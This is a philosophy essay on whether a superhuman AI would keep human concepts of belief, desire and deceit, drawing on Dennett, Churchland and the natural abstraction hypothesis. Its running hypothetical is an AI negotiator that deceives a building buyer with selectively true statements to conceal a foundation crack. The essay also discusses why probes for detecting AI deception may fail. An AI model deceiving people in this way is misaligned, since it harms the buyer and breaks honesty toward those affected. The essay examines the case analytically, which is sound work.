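# Whether superhuman AI would keep human concepts of belief, intention and deceit

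## What it would mean for a machine to keep or replace our concepts of mind

People explain one another by what they believe, want, intend and hide. A woman runs for the bus because she wants to catch it and thinks it is about to leave. A man praises a bad meal because he doesn't want to hurt the cook. Philosophers call this everyday practice of predicting and explaining people *folk psychology*. It relies on *mental concepts* such as belief, desire, intention and deceit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists moral, legal, educational and clinical work among the things that philosophers take folk psychology to support. A court that separates murder from manslaughter, for instance, has to ask what the accused intended.

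AI systems predict people too, and many learn to do it from human writing, which is full of concepts like belief, intention and deceit. A system far beyond human ability might keep using these concepts, or it might draw finer distinctions or find more useful categories that have no name in any human language. To judge which is more likely, we first need terms for describing what it means for a machine to keep a concept.

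### Ontologies and hidden quantities

A system's *ontology* is the set of categories and variables in which it models the world. An estate agent models a building as rooms, floor area and rent, while a structural engineer models it as loads, spans and bearing walls. The engineer can also use the estate agent's ontology when she is looking for a flat. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on what ontologies AI systems might acquire, points out that there is no reason to suppose an agent has exactly one.

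The same essay distinguishes ordinary changes of mind from ontological shifts, which change the categories themselves. Learning that a particular dog exists is an ordinary change, because it adds one item to a category the learner already had. Ceasing to believe in dogs as a class, or radically revising what kind of thing a dog is, is an ontological shift. Similarly, finding out that a certain seller lied is an ordinary change, while no longer sorting sellers into honest and deceitful would be an ontological shift.

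A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. A doctor who sees a fever, a rash and an odd blood count, for example, supposes an infection because it would explain all three. On one influential view, belief is also a latent variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Eliminative Materialism* describes this view, called theory-theory, on which mental states are posits of an informal theory, justified by how they account for behaviour. Nobody sees a buyer's belief that a building is sound, but supposing that she has it explains why she skips the second survey and why she is so shocked to find defects a year later.

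The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) that folk psychology has laws of the same form as those of physics, with propositions in place of numbers. In mechanics, a body with mass *m* and a net force *f* acting on it accelerates at *f/m*, for any values of *m* and *f*. In folk psychology, if a person desires that *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p*, and is able to bring about *q*, then she brings about *q*, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another strategy. This holds, roughly, for any *p* and *q*. Churchland concluded that folk psychology, as a theory, could be false, and he expected neuroscience to displace it.

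Some deny that folk psychology is a theory, and hold instead that people understand others by simulating them, or through a skill with stories about people's reasons. We can ask whether mental concepts fit the world without settling this dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the question requires only the weak assumption that people have such concepts and that the concepts ascribe certain properties to mental states.

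### A negotiator that says only true things

Suppose the owner of an office building lets an AI system negotiate the sale. The system's files include an engineer's report of a serious crack in the foundations. A buyer asks what condition the building is in. The system replies that the roof is two years old, that the building passed its latest fire inspection and that no tenant has complained about the structure in ten years. All of this is true. Reassured, the buyer decides against getting a survey and signs. Suppose also that the system would have suggested a survey if it hadn't had the engineer's report, so the report affected what it chose to say.

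When the buyer learns of the crack, she says that the system deceived her. She means, roughly, that it knew about the crack, wanted her to believe there was none, and chose its words to make her believe that. Her complaint therefore depends on the concepts of knowing, wanting and believing, so a problem with any of them is also a problem for the concept of deceit.

### Three questions that look like one

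The question "Would a superhuman AI still have the concept of deceit?" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often switch between them.

Keeping a concept can mean being able to predict how people use it. A historian of demonology can tell you which fits a priest of the time would have blamed on a demon, though she doesn't believe in demons. A *modelled concept* is one that a system represents only to predict the people who use it. The negotiator might correctly forecast that a jury would call its answers deceitful, and it might get every hard case in a law school examination right. That would show only that it has at least a modelled concept of deceit.

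The question can also mean whether the system uses the concept itself. A *working concept* is one that a system uses in its own predictions, plans and goals. If the negotiator drafts ten replies, marks the ones that would deceive, and counts the marks for or against sending them, deceit is a working concept. If it instead ranks the replies by the chance of a signature, less the expected cost of a lawsuit, the jury's use of the word "deceit" affects the ranking only through the system's forecast of what a jury would do.

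Having the working concept doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since con artists have an excellent grasp of it. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that an AI that is good enough at predicting the world will know exactly what its operators meant by a task, and the worry is that it won't care. Knowing what people mean, planning in their terms and sharing their aims are different things, and evidence of the first is only weak evidence of the others.

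The line between a modelled concept and a working one is harder to draw for belief than for deceit. To predict that the buyer will sign, the negotiator probably has to represent what she thinks the building is like. If it does so with a variable that behaves as beliefs are supposed to, responding to what she hears and combining with what she wants, then belief is already a working concept for the negotiator, at least as applied to her.

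A machine could usefully apply the concept to others even if the concept were not true of the machine itself. Churchland wrote that a Martian could justly ascribe beliefs and desires to humans by applying the principles of folk psychology to their behaviour, even if the Martian's own psychology were very different.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, behaved as though it wanted to win, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stresses that it had no passion for chess. Whether it wanted to win depends on what wanting requires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ascribing beliefs and desires captures patterns that are real only in a mild sense, as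 centres of gravity are. If that is right, successful prediction is most of the justification one can ask for, and the negotiator's pattern of answers, with and without the engineer's report, is strong evidence that it was being deceitful. Someone who thinks beliefs and desires must be inner states that cause behaviour will treat the same pattern as a reason to examine the negotiator's internal workings.

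The answers can combine in almost any way. A small child who hides a broken cup behind the sofa arguably fits the description of a deceiver before having a working concept of deceit. The Martian has the working concept but may not fit the description at all.

### Four things that can happen to a concept

Scientists have replaced plenty of theories, and the concepts in the old ones have not all gone the same way.

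Some concepts survive a change of theory. Physicists' account of light changed almost beyond recognition when they came to understand electromagnetic radiation, but nobody concluded that light didn't exist. They identified it with one form of that radiation. A category can also survive the loss of its name. Doctors no longer diagnose "consumption", but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the word picked out a real disease, which they now call tuberculosis. If a superhuman system keeps deceit in this sense, it has a category that covers the same cases as ours, perhaps with no English label and a far better account of how such cases come about. "It deceived the buyer" is then true in the machine's terms as well as in ours.

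Memory had a different history, in which researchers divided one concept into several. An operation by William Scoville damaged the temporal lobe of a patient known as HM, and researchers at first thought HM had a general loss of memory. Then, as LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recount in *A little history goes a long way*, Brenda Milner and Suzanne Corkin found that HM and other amnesic patients could still learn motor skills, such as drawing an object while looking at its reflection in a mirror, though they could not consciously remember having learned them. In 1980 Larry Squire and Neal Cohen proposed that this kind of brain damage affects only declarative memory, the kind a person can consciously experience. Researchers also divide declarative memory into episodic memory (of events) and semantic memory (of facts). Outside declarative memory, *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* lists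 habits, skills, priming and simple forms of conditioning. Squire and Wixted (2011) remark that the categories in use today "are not fixed and were not easily established".

A concept is *refined* when new distinctions are drawn within its old boundary. Old statements that use it mostly stay true but become too coarse. "HM lost his memory" is still true, but we can now ask which kind of memory he lost. We might come to ask the same about "It deceived the buyer". A better theory might distinguish steering her towards a false belief from leaving one uncorrected, or seeking her error for its own sake from accepting it as a by-product of the sale. The buyer would still be right that she was deceived, but her claim would be less specific than she thought.

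In other cases the new classification cuts across the old one. Ptolemy's astronomers counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus's followers did the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* uses this example to explain why translation between two such schemes fails, since each sorts the same objects into groups that the other lacks. The word survived but the grouping did not, which is the reverse of what happened with consumption. So whether an AI system still uses the word "deceive" is weak evidence of whether it has kept the concept.

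Suppose that the negotiator's successor sorts messages by how far they shift the listener's expectations and how easily the listener could check them. It might put the remark about the roof in one group with an honest seller's reassurances, and the silence about the foundations in another with a doctor's tactful pause. Its categories would then *cut across* deceit. People could still say truly that the machine deceived the buyer, even though no single category in the system would correspond to deceit, just as gardeners can say truly that there are weeds in the lawn even though botany doesn't use the category of weeds.

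There is no sharp line between refining a concept and cutting across it, and philosophers disagree about a similar case. Paul Griffiths has argued that psychology should drop the category of emotion because it groups together automatic states such as fear, states that depend more on thought, such as jealousy, and states that are social constructions. These three kinds, he argues, very probably depend on quite different mechanisms. His critics reply that such variety is not enough reason to drop a category, since psychology would then have to drop memory too. I think the critics have a point about memory, whatever one decides about emotion, because psychologists found that the word covers very different systems and still find it useful.

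Finally, a concept can be *discarded*. In the late seventeenth century, Johann Joachim Becher and Georg Ernst Stahl explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a fire-like element in combustible bodies. The theory also covered rusting, but it had trouble explaining why metals gain weight as they rust. Antoine Lavoisier's account, in which oxygen combines with the burning substance, eventually replaced it. This took longer than textbooks suggest; the historian Hasok Chang told Chemistry World that numerous respected chemists never joined Lavoisier's side. Chemists today say that phlogiston does not exist, rather than reclassifying it as something else.

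If the concept of deceit were discarded as phlogiston was, "it deceived the buyer" would fail as an explanation. The crack, the answers and the signature would all remain, just as logs still burn, but it would no longer be true that the machine knew one thing and wanted her to believe another. This might be because nothing in the machine comes close to being a belief or a desire, although humans have both. In that case, humans could still deceive, but the machine could not. Or, as Churchland expected, humans may have no beliefs or desires either, in which case the buyer never believed that the building was sound.

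The philosopher David Lewis treated everyday mental terms as names for whatever fills a certain role, so that a term is empty only if nothing comes close to filling it. Closeness is a matter of degree, as the case of phlogiston shows. In the late eighteenth century, several prominent supporters of the phlogiston theory identified phlogiston with hydrogen. If that identification had stuck, phlogiston might now count as a concept that survived. How people judge a machine's "beliefs" may likewise depend partly on how much difference they are willing to tolerate.

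These changes apply to working concepts, the ones a machine uses in its own reasoning. A machine can still model how people use a concept after changing or discarding it, just as a modern chemist who has read Joseph Priestley can predict when he would have written "dephlogisticated air" for what Lavoisier called oxygen. A machine could therefore stop reasoning with the concept of deceit and still use the word without error in conversation.

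### Why the answer matters

People use concepts such as belief, intention and deceit to instruct AI systems and to try to interpret their internals. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an agent's goals are specified in terms of its model of the world, so even a machine for making paperclips needs paperclips in its model. The owner of the building may tell the negotiator not to deceive buyers. If the negotiator has deceit only as a modelled concept, the instruction may become "avoid what buyers will later call deceit". That rule is worse because it permits hiding any fault that the buyer will never discover. If the negotiator's ontology changes after it has adopted the instruction, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning, which researchers call an ontological crisis.

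Reading the internals runs into a similar difficulty. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to detect some property, and they might train one on examples that people have labelled deceptive. If the system keeps deceit as a separate category, there is a category for the probe to detect, but if the system divides cases differently, the probe may learn a mix of features that fits the labelled examples and fails on new ones. Both jobs would be easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true, that is, if a wide variety of learners arrived at the same summaries of the world. Otherwise people may have to ask the system to explain its categories, and the essay warns that this adds another point of failure, since a system that can explain itself can also mislead.

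## Whether a far better predictor would still need belief and desire

The concept of deceit depends on the concepts of belief and desire. People may rely on these two only because they think slowly and can't see what goes on inside one another's heads. A system that could predict a person's actions from physics might have no use for either concept.

Daniel Dennett considered a nearly identical case more than forty years ago, with Martians instead of computers. He argued that the Martians would miss something real, however well they predicted.

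### Three ways to predict what something will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies, or stances, for predicting a system. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what the system consists of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook takes this stance when she predicts what will happen if she leaves a pot on the burner too long. In principle the physical stance works on everything, but for most things it requires far too much calculation.

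Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores what a system is made of and assumes it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method works only for designed behaviour, so predicting what the clock would do if it were filled with liquid helium requires physics.

Someone who takes the *intentional stance* works out what a system ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act rationally on both. Dennett gave rules for attributing these beliefs and desires. By default, the predictor assumes the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience, which is why people rarely accept "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from someone who watched the loading. A false belief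 needs a special explanation, which will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. Someone who falls for a lie, for example, correctly believes that he was told it. The default desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, plus whatever the system thinks will help it get them. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that downward as the evidence requires.

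The buyer of the office building has heard only good news about it, and she wants a sound building without needless expense. So she will probably skip the survey, and we can predict this without knowing anything about her neurons.

Predictions of this kind are coarse. We may be able to predict that a politician will side with the unions against his party, but not the exact words of his speech. But coarse predictions are easy to chain together. Dennett observed that if the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, anyone could foresee the president's meeting with the cabinet, the suspension, the news conference, the editorials and the letters about the editorials. No practical extension of physics or biology would let us predict all of this.

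Dennett held that a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in volume. He excluded a lectern, even though it behaves just as it would if it believed itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He argued that describing it this way adds no predictive power, since we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to match. He did count thermostats as believers, at the bottom of a scale that rises to human beings without a sharp break.

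The strategy also requires no assumptions about what is inside the system. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, illustrates this with two robots imagined by Dennett that both act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions with a quite different program. The same beliefs and desires predict all three equally well when their actions are described in everyday terms. A machine can therefore ascribe a belief to Mary without information about how, or even whether, her brain stores it as a separate item.

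### The Martians and the stockbroker

The reply about the lectern creates a new difficulty. If something counts as a believer because the intentional stance lets us predict it in ways we otherwise couldn't, then whether it is a believer seems to depend on how clever we are. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the problem by imagining Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. When they look at Wall Street, they see only particles, with no brokers or bids, and they can calculate days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. Perhaps, then, people are believers to one another but not to the Martians.

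Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact motions of his finger as he dials and vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But countless other motions, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed an objective pattern, just as someone who thinks only one particular spark plug could fit an engine hasn't understood the engine.

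The pattern matters most to a Martian that wants to change what happens, for example by stopping the order. If it jammed the broker's telephone, he would use a colleague's. It could calculate from physics what would follow from a cut cable or a sore throat, and each time it would find that the order still went through. "He wants the shares and believes that he can order them" sums up all those calculations and also suggests what would work, which is persuading him that the shares are a bad buy.

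Dennett then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, and her half of the conversation makes clear that someone dear to her will be home within the hour with his boss and is to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by tracing a vast number of interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

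An audience member in Oxford objected that the Martian could have predicted the human's words too, since the human is also a physical system. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter so cut off from events on the road could produce a true sentence about them.

One objection is that the contest proves less than this. Suppose the human sees a rock start to roll down a rugged slope, notices there is nothing for it to catch on, and predicts that it will reach the bottom. A Martian that can only calculate the bounces one by one would be just as astonished by the prediction, yet nobody thinks the rock has beliefs. This Martian cannot see that many different paths lead to the same outcome, and it could learn to see this without acquiring the concept of belief.

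The objection is right about the contest as Dennett described it, but he could have pointed out that the driver, unlike the rock, responds to what he is told. A second call to say that dinner is off would send the car somewhere else. To predict this with little computation, the Martian needs a variable that changes with what the driver hears and combines with what he is trying to do. Such a variable has most of the functions of a belief.

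### What makes a pattern real

A sceptic can still ask what it means for the pattern to be objectively there. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed a test and tried it on pictures made of dots. Each picture, or frame, has ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled every row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produced five black squares that Dennett called "bar code". The program also added random errors, from very few in one frame to so many in another that no one can see the squares.

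The test is how many bits it takes to transmit a frame exactly. The crudest method is the *bit map*, which lists the colour of every dot and so takes 900 bits. If no shorter description exists, the dots are random in the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's sense. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

For example, take a frame in which nine dots are wrong. One can send the rule for the squares and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so the nine exceptions cost about 90 bits, and the total is far below 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, which is worse than the bit map. But a better code can exploit the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones. By the standard formula from information theory, the cost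 per dot is then

−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits,

or about 730 bits for the frame. The squares are still a real pattern, though they save much less. If half the dots are wrong, each dot costs a full bit and the rule saves nothing.

Dennett pointed out that naming a frame "A" and sending that single letter would not work as a general way to shorten the message. A general system would need a name for every possible frame, and the names would then have to be as long as the bit map.

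This test doesn't depend on human eyesight. If someone wrote out the dots as a string of digits, people would no longer notice the squares, but the short description would still exist. Dennett added that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that people can't. His criterion therefore supports both sides of the argument about AI. If belief and desire are real patterns, a machine can find them, but there may also be patterns in human behaviour that no human has ever noticed.

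Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to show how much calculation we can avoid by attributing beliefs and desires. The only rule is that a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is at the next tick, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. In principle, one could build a universal computer in this grid and run a chess program on it, though this might take some ten trillion cells. Someone who applies the rule will predict the configuration perfectly, but to find the next chess move she has to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realises that it is playing chess can look for White's best move in her head, though she may go wrong because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

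The example also shows that a short description may take a lot of computation to use. The rule of Life fits in a sentence and is shorter than any book on chess, but predicting with it requires a long list of cells and many steps. A system with a deadline has to limit the steps as well as the bits, and predicting from belief and desire reduces both.

### Jones, Brown and Ella

Two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones sees a simple pattern with a lot of noise. Brown finds some order in that noise, so his description is more complicated but has an error rate of only about 5 per cent. Both bet on what will come next, at odds that allow for their errors, and both get rich. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that Brown has to work much harder for each prediction, while Jones can place more bets in the same time. Which pattern is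 better depends on how serious an error is and how much effort is available for each prediction. Engineers make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

Dennett then imagined Jones and Brown each predicting what a woman called Ella will do from an account of her beliefs and desires. The accounts mostly agree, but Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. Dennett thought that even if she does, Brown need not have been right about her, because Jones can count the case among the errors he has allowed for, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts whether she will order the steak or the lobster. If each account has its share of successes, and neither man can find a pattern in his failures that would let him improve, both may go on predicting well over the long run while disagreeing about crucial cases. On Dennett's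 view, no deeper fact would then settle which account gave Ella's real beliefs.

He still held that an interpretation is wrong if it needs ever stranger stories to explain away its failures. But he rejected the philosopher Donald Davidson's comparison of two good interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Every reading on one scale converts exactly into a reading on the other, but Jones's and Brown's interpretations can't be converted this way because Jones and Brown make different bets.

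A superhuman system and a human could be in the same position regarding the office buyer. In the betting case, Brown keeps Jones's pattern and adds detail, so a machine in Brown's place would have refined our concepts. In Ella's case, the two descriptions diverge, perhaps only in rare situations, and years of agreement about ordinary behaviour would not reveal the difference.

Jones and Brown disagree about which beliefs and desires Ella has, but both describe her in those terms, so her case doesn't show that a machine could do without belief and desire. The tie between them also depends partly on how closely they can study her. Dennett granted that the evidence would favour Brown in the last moments before Ella acts, and that a close enough study of her might have shown this earlier, but he counted such a study as a move down to the design or physical stance. A superhuman system might make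 that move routinely, and so break ties that people can't.

### The argument from the cost of prediction

The materials are now in place for an argument that a superhuman but finite system would use the concepts of belief and desire:

1. Prediction has a cost in computing, time and measurement, and a finite system has a limited supply of each.
2. Compression lowers the cost, because a system with a shorter description of something has less to observe, store and calculate.
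3. People compress well as believers and wanters. A few facts about what someone has heard and what she is after can predict a great deal of what she will do.
4. The system has reason to predict people.

So the system has reason to use variables that play the roles of belief and desire, which would make belief and desire working concepts. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 essay on what Dennett's view means for AI safety, similarly suggests in a footnote that it may be hard to stop increasingly intelligent systems from discovering a pattern that compresses the data so well, "at least until they get much smarter" and can model people as collections of cells. Even then, the essay adds, they would know that people model one another as agents. That knowledge alone would give them only a modelled concept.

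The premise about the resources prediction requires is the safest, and the need for measurement is easy to overlook. In the Game of Life every cell is visible, and Nozick's Martians somehow know where all the particles are, but the negotiator has only an email exchange. However fast it computes, it can't simulate the physics of the buyer's brain without knowing its state.

The argument is weakest in its premise about people. Its stock example compares folk psychology only with a description close to the bit map. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but it is hopeless to calculate this by following the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles. To show that a superhuman system would choose belief and desire, we would have to compare them with every other compact description of people, including those nobody has thought of. The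 argument gives a strong reason to expect some compression of this general kind, but a weaker reason to expect belief and desire in particular.

#### What more computing power changes

More computing power might seem to weaken the case for compression. A machine with a thousand times our resources might stop using shortcuts to predict people, just as people with calculators stop using tricks for mental arithmetic.

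Greater power would mainly make Brown's kind of pattern practical to use. Where a person thinks "she believes the building is sound", the system could store a credence, a probability between 0 and 1, for each of forty claims about the building, along with how likely she is to recall each claim under pressure. It could add the effects of fatigue and mood, or a model of particular circuits in her brain. All of these are still compressions, since none of them tracks her atoms. Greater power therefore weakens the case for coarse concepts much more than it weakens the case for compression.

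Even the coarse concepts of belief and desire might survive. Computing power used on one buyer is not available for another, and planning uses it up quickly. If the negotiator considers ten things it might say, ten replies to each and ten responses to each reply, it must evaluate a thousand branches, and a quick prediction for every branch may be more useful than an excellent one for a few. Physicists who know relativity still use Newtonian mechanics for bridges, and a superhuman system could use belief and desire for most purposes and something finer when a lot is at stake.

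#### Predicting peers and itself

Dennett noticed a flaw in his own contest. To compete with the human, the Martian has to treat him as someone who makes predictions and wants to win. Dennett used this flaw to argue that Martians might fail to see that people are believers but can't lack the concepts of belief and desire, because intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and their fellows.

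The argument from computing power is that a system's advantage over humans doesn't give it an advantage over rivals with as much computing power as it has. It can't simulate those rivals in full and still have power left to act on the result. If each tries to simulate the other, including the other's simulation of it, neither will finish. It takes far less computing power to reason that a rival has seen the engineer's report and wants a lower price, and so will bring up the foundations. More computing power doesn't remove the need to reason about beliefs and desires in this way if the rivals are becoming more powerful too.

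This restores much of the pressure to compress, if the peers cannot inspect one another's internal states. Copies of a single system might exchange those states, or one copy might work through a question and tell the others the answer. They would need to guess at each other's beliefs less than people do. Systems with competing owners have reasons to hide their workings, so Dennett's argument is stronger for them.

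Concepts that suit peers may suit people badly, and vice versa. Dennett's default desires, such as those for food and comfort, come from human life, and *Grokking the Intentional Stance* notes that the range of desires possible for AI systems is clearly much wider. So the argument from peers supports general notions of what a system knows and what it is trying to bring about more strongly than it supports the rest of the human concepts.

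Dennett claimed that beings who "observe, theorize, predict, communicate" view themselves as intentional systems. Prediction alone can't be enough for that, because a weather model predicts and has no representation of itself. The claim is more convincing for a system that plans how to get information. Suppose the buyer had sent an AI agent of her own, and the agent had to decide whether to pay for a survey. The survey is worth paying for only if different findings would lead the agent to act differently. The agent therefore has to represent that it doesn't yet know the state of the foundations, and that after the survey it will. A variable for what it will have learned, separate from the variable for what is true, is close to a concept of its own beliefs.

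### Churchland's case that folk psychology is false

All of this assumes that belief and desire describe people well. Churchland disagreed, and expected neuroscience to displace folk psychology. His view is called *eliminative materialism* because it would eliminate beliefs and desires themselves along with the theory. He agreed that people predict one another with remarkable success, but he thought folk psychology would look much less impressive if we judged it on its whole record, as we would a less familiar theory.

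Churchland's first complaint was that folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, creative imagination, sleep, the retrieval of memories, or how someone catches a fly ball on the run. He thought learning was an especially serious gap. Folk psychology treats learning as storing and manipulating beliefs, but a child has to learn how to form and store beliefs in the first place, and beliefs can't explain how the child does that.

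He also thought it had stopped developing. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, and over the past two or three thousand years they have gradually given up such explanations for everything except the higher animals. He wrote that we are hardly better at explaining even human behaviour in these terms than Sophocles was.

Churchland's third complaint, which he considered the worst, was that folk psychology stands apart from the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience fit together into one account of what human beings are and how they move. Beliefs and desires have no visible place in it. He compared them to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

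#### How defenders reply

The gaps matter less if folk psychology was never meant to explain sleep or how people catch balls, just as a street map is not false because it leaves out the drains. Churchland himself said the gaps showed only that the theory was superficial and might be false. A superhuman system would need further concepts for these subjects, but it could add them without replacing belief and desire.

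Predicting people from their beliefs and desires may have changed little since Sophocles because it works, rather than because it has stagnated. When people stopped ascribing anger to the wind, they may have been learning where the method applies, since the wind's supposed moods never helped anyone to predict it. Dennett made a similar point about astrology, remarking that no one has got rich by betting on the patterns its followers see everywhere, only by selling them to others.

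The best-known reply about the fit with neuroscience comes from functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of. If many kinds of machinery could fill the role of belief, we shouldn't expect to find a neat match for it in the brain. Churchland answered with a parody. An alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" is also a functional state, defined by a tendency to shine and to melt when heated, and that chemistry therefore couldn't refute it. The parody succeeds against anyone who thinks that calling a concept "functional" protects it from refutation. It is less effective against Dennett, who rests his case on prediction. By Churchland's own account, the alchemists' successes came more from know-how handed down from master to apprentice than from their theory of spirits, whereas the prediction about Mrs Gardner's visitors depends directly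 on what the driver has heard and what he wants.

Some defenders say that folk psychology describes how people ought to reason, so no discovery about the brain could refute it. Churchland replied that its laws rely on logical relations between propositions just as the gas law relies on arithmetical relations between numbers, and nobody thinks the gas law prescribes how gases ought to behave. Some of folk psychology's laws also describe no ideal, such as the law that people are shattered when they fail to get what they desire with all their heart. Stich thought much of what Dennett said was close to true, but wanted to rid Dennett's account of its "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". A predictor that models how people actually reason, including their mistakes, should do better than one that starts from ideal reasoning and then adjusts for their mistakes.

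Dennett replied to Churchland that a detailed neuroscience is bound to explain some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but that people will not switch to it if its description of a person is scarcely shorter than the bit map, which records every detail. He allowed that a better general-purpose system was possible and offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on one. A superhuman AI might switch to such a system even if people would not, because a description too cumbersome for us might be easy for the AI to use.

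Dennett and Churchland are also closer than their slogans suggest. Stich points out that Dennett called himself an eliminative materialist about beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them, and hoped to keep tidier successors that preserve what is worth caring about. *Method Before Ontology*, a retrospective paper on the founders of eliminativism, reads them as offering a procedure for revising, replacing or dropping psychological concepts under pressure from science. On that reading, Dennett and Churchland differ largely in how much revision they expect.

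#### Whether the view refutes itself

A more direct objection is that eliminative materialism can't be stated coherently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this charge to C. D. Broad, who argued in 1925 that saying people are wrong about having mental states presupposes misjudgements, which are themselves mental states. A common modern version is that sincerely asserting something expresses a belief, so anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs is expressing one.

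Eliminative materialists usually reply that this argument assumes what is in dispute. They deny that assertion and error depend on beliefs, and expect a better theory to explain both in other terms. They often compare the argument to one a vitalist could make. A vitalist thinks that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit, so he could argue that anyone who denies vital spirit refutes herself, since if she were right she would be dead and unable to claim anything. His argument fails because his opponent has a different account of being alive.

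The comparison is fair, but biologists can now say what being alive consists in without mentioning spirits, while eliminative materialists have mostly yet to explain assertion and error without appealing to belief. Tümkaya (2022), in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, reviewed the common objections and concluded that the view survives most of them, though this does not show that it is true.

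Whether or not the charge succeeds, it has little bearing on what a machine would do, because a machine could stop using the concept of belief without asserting that there are no beliefs. It would still need some way to register that its model of the world had been wrong, and that requires at least a distinction between how it represents things and how they are.

### Why past success might not carry over

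Dennett's case rests on a long record of successful prediction. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a problem with relying on such a record. Many arguments that AI is dangerous rest on the prediction that a system will do something new and disastrous because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" just means a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, Shah asked, why expect the stance to stay reliable in situations nobody has observed, such as human extinction? He accepted the stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but thought an argument about risk also needed something like facts about how the system works inside, trends to extrapolate, or knowledge of the kinds of solution its training tends to favour.

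One possible reply is that a system should count as an agent only if the intentional description also holds in new cases. But knowing in advance that it will requires assumptions about what produces the behaviour, which is what Shah was asking for. Any formal test for agents based only on past behaviour has the same limitation. Dennett thought it beyond doubt that there is a pattern of belief and desire in what people do, but he considered it plausible and far from certain that a similar pattern in the brain produces it, perhaps as sentences in an inner language. Such a mechanism would help explain why the pattern persists when circumstances change. Evolution also shaped people to believe and want roughly what they ought to. An AI system has a different history, so if its behaviour has fitted the pattern so far, that needs a separate explanation.

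The same problem affects a superhuman system's predictions of people. The intentional stance predicts people worst when they are exhausted, confused or deceiving themselves. Dennett held that in some of these cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has. Such cases are uncommon in ordinary life, but a very capable system could learn to cause them. If the negotiator kept the buyer talking until three in the morning, a model of her attention and fatigue might be better than any list of her beliefs at predicting whether she would sign.

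## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

Jones's account of Ella can't be converted into Brown's, and a superhuman system might describe people in terms much further from ours. We would like to know in advance whether its terms will convert into ours.

The main difficulty, popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two models can make identical predictions and still have quite different internal structures. A machine could therefore agree with us about everything people will do without sharing any of our concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that translation is still possible under certain conditions. Their theorems grew out of a broader conjecture called the natural abstraction hypothesis.

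### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed the hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he splits it into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself holds all the information that is relevant far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
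- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. People think about bottles in roughly these terms, and Wentworth expects other minds to do so too.

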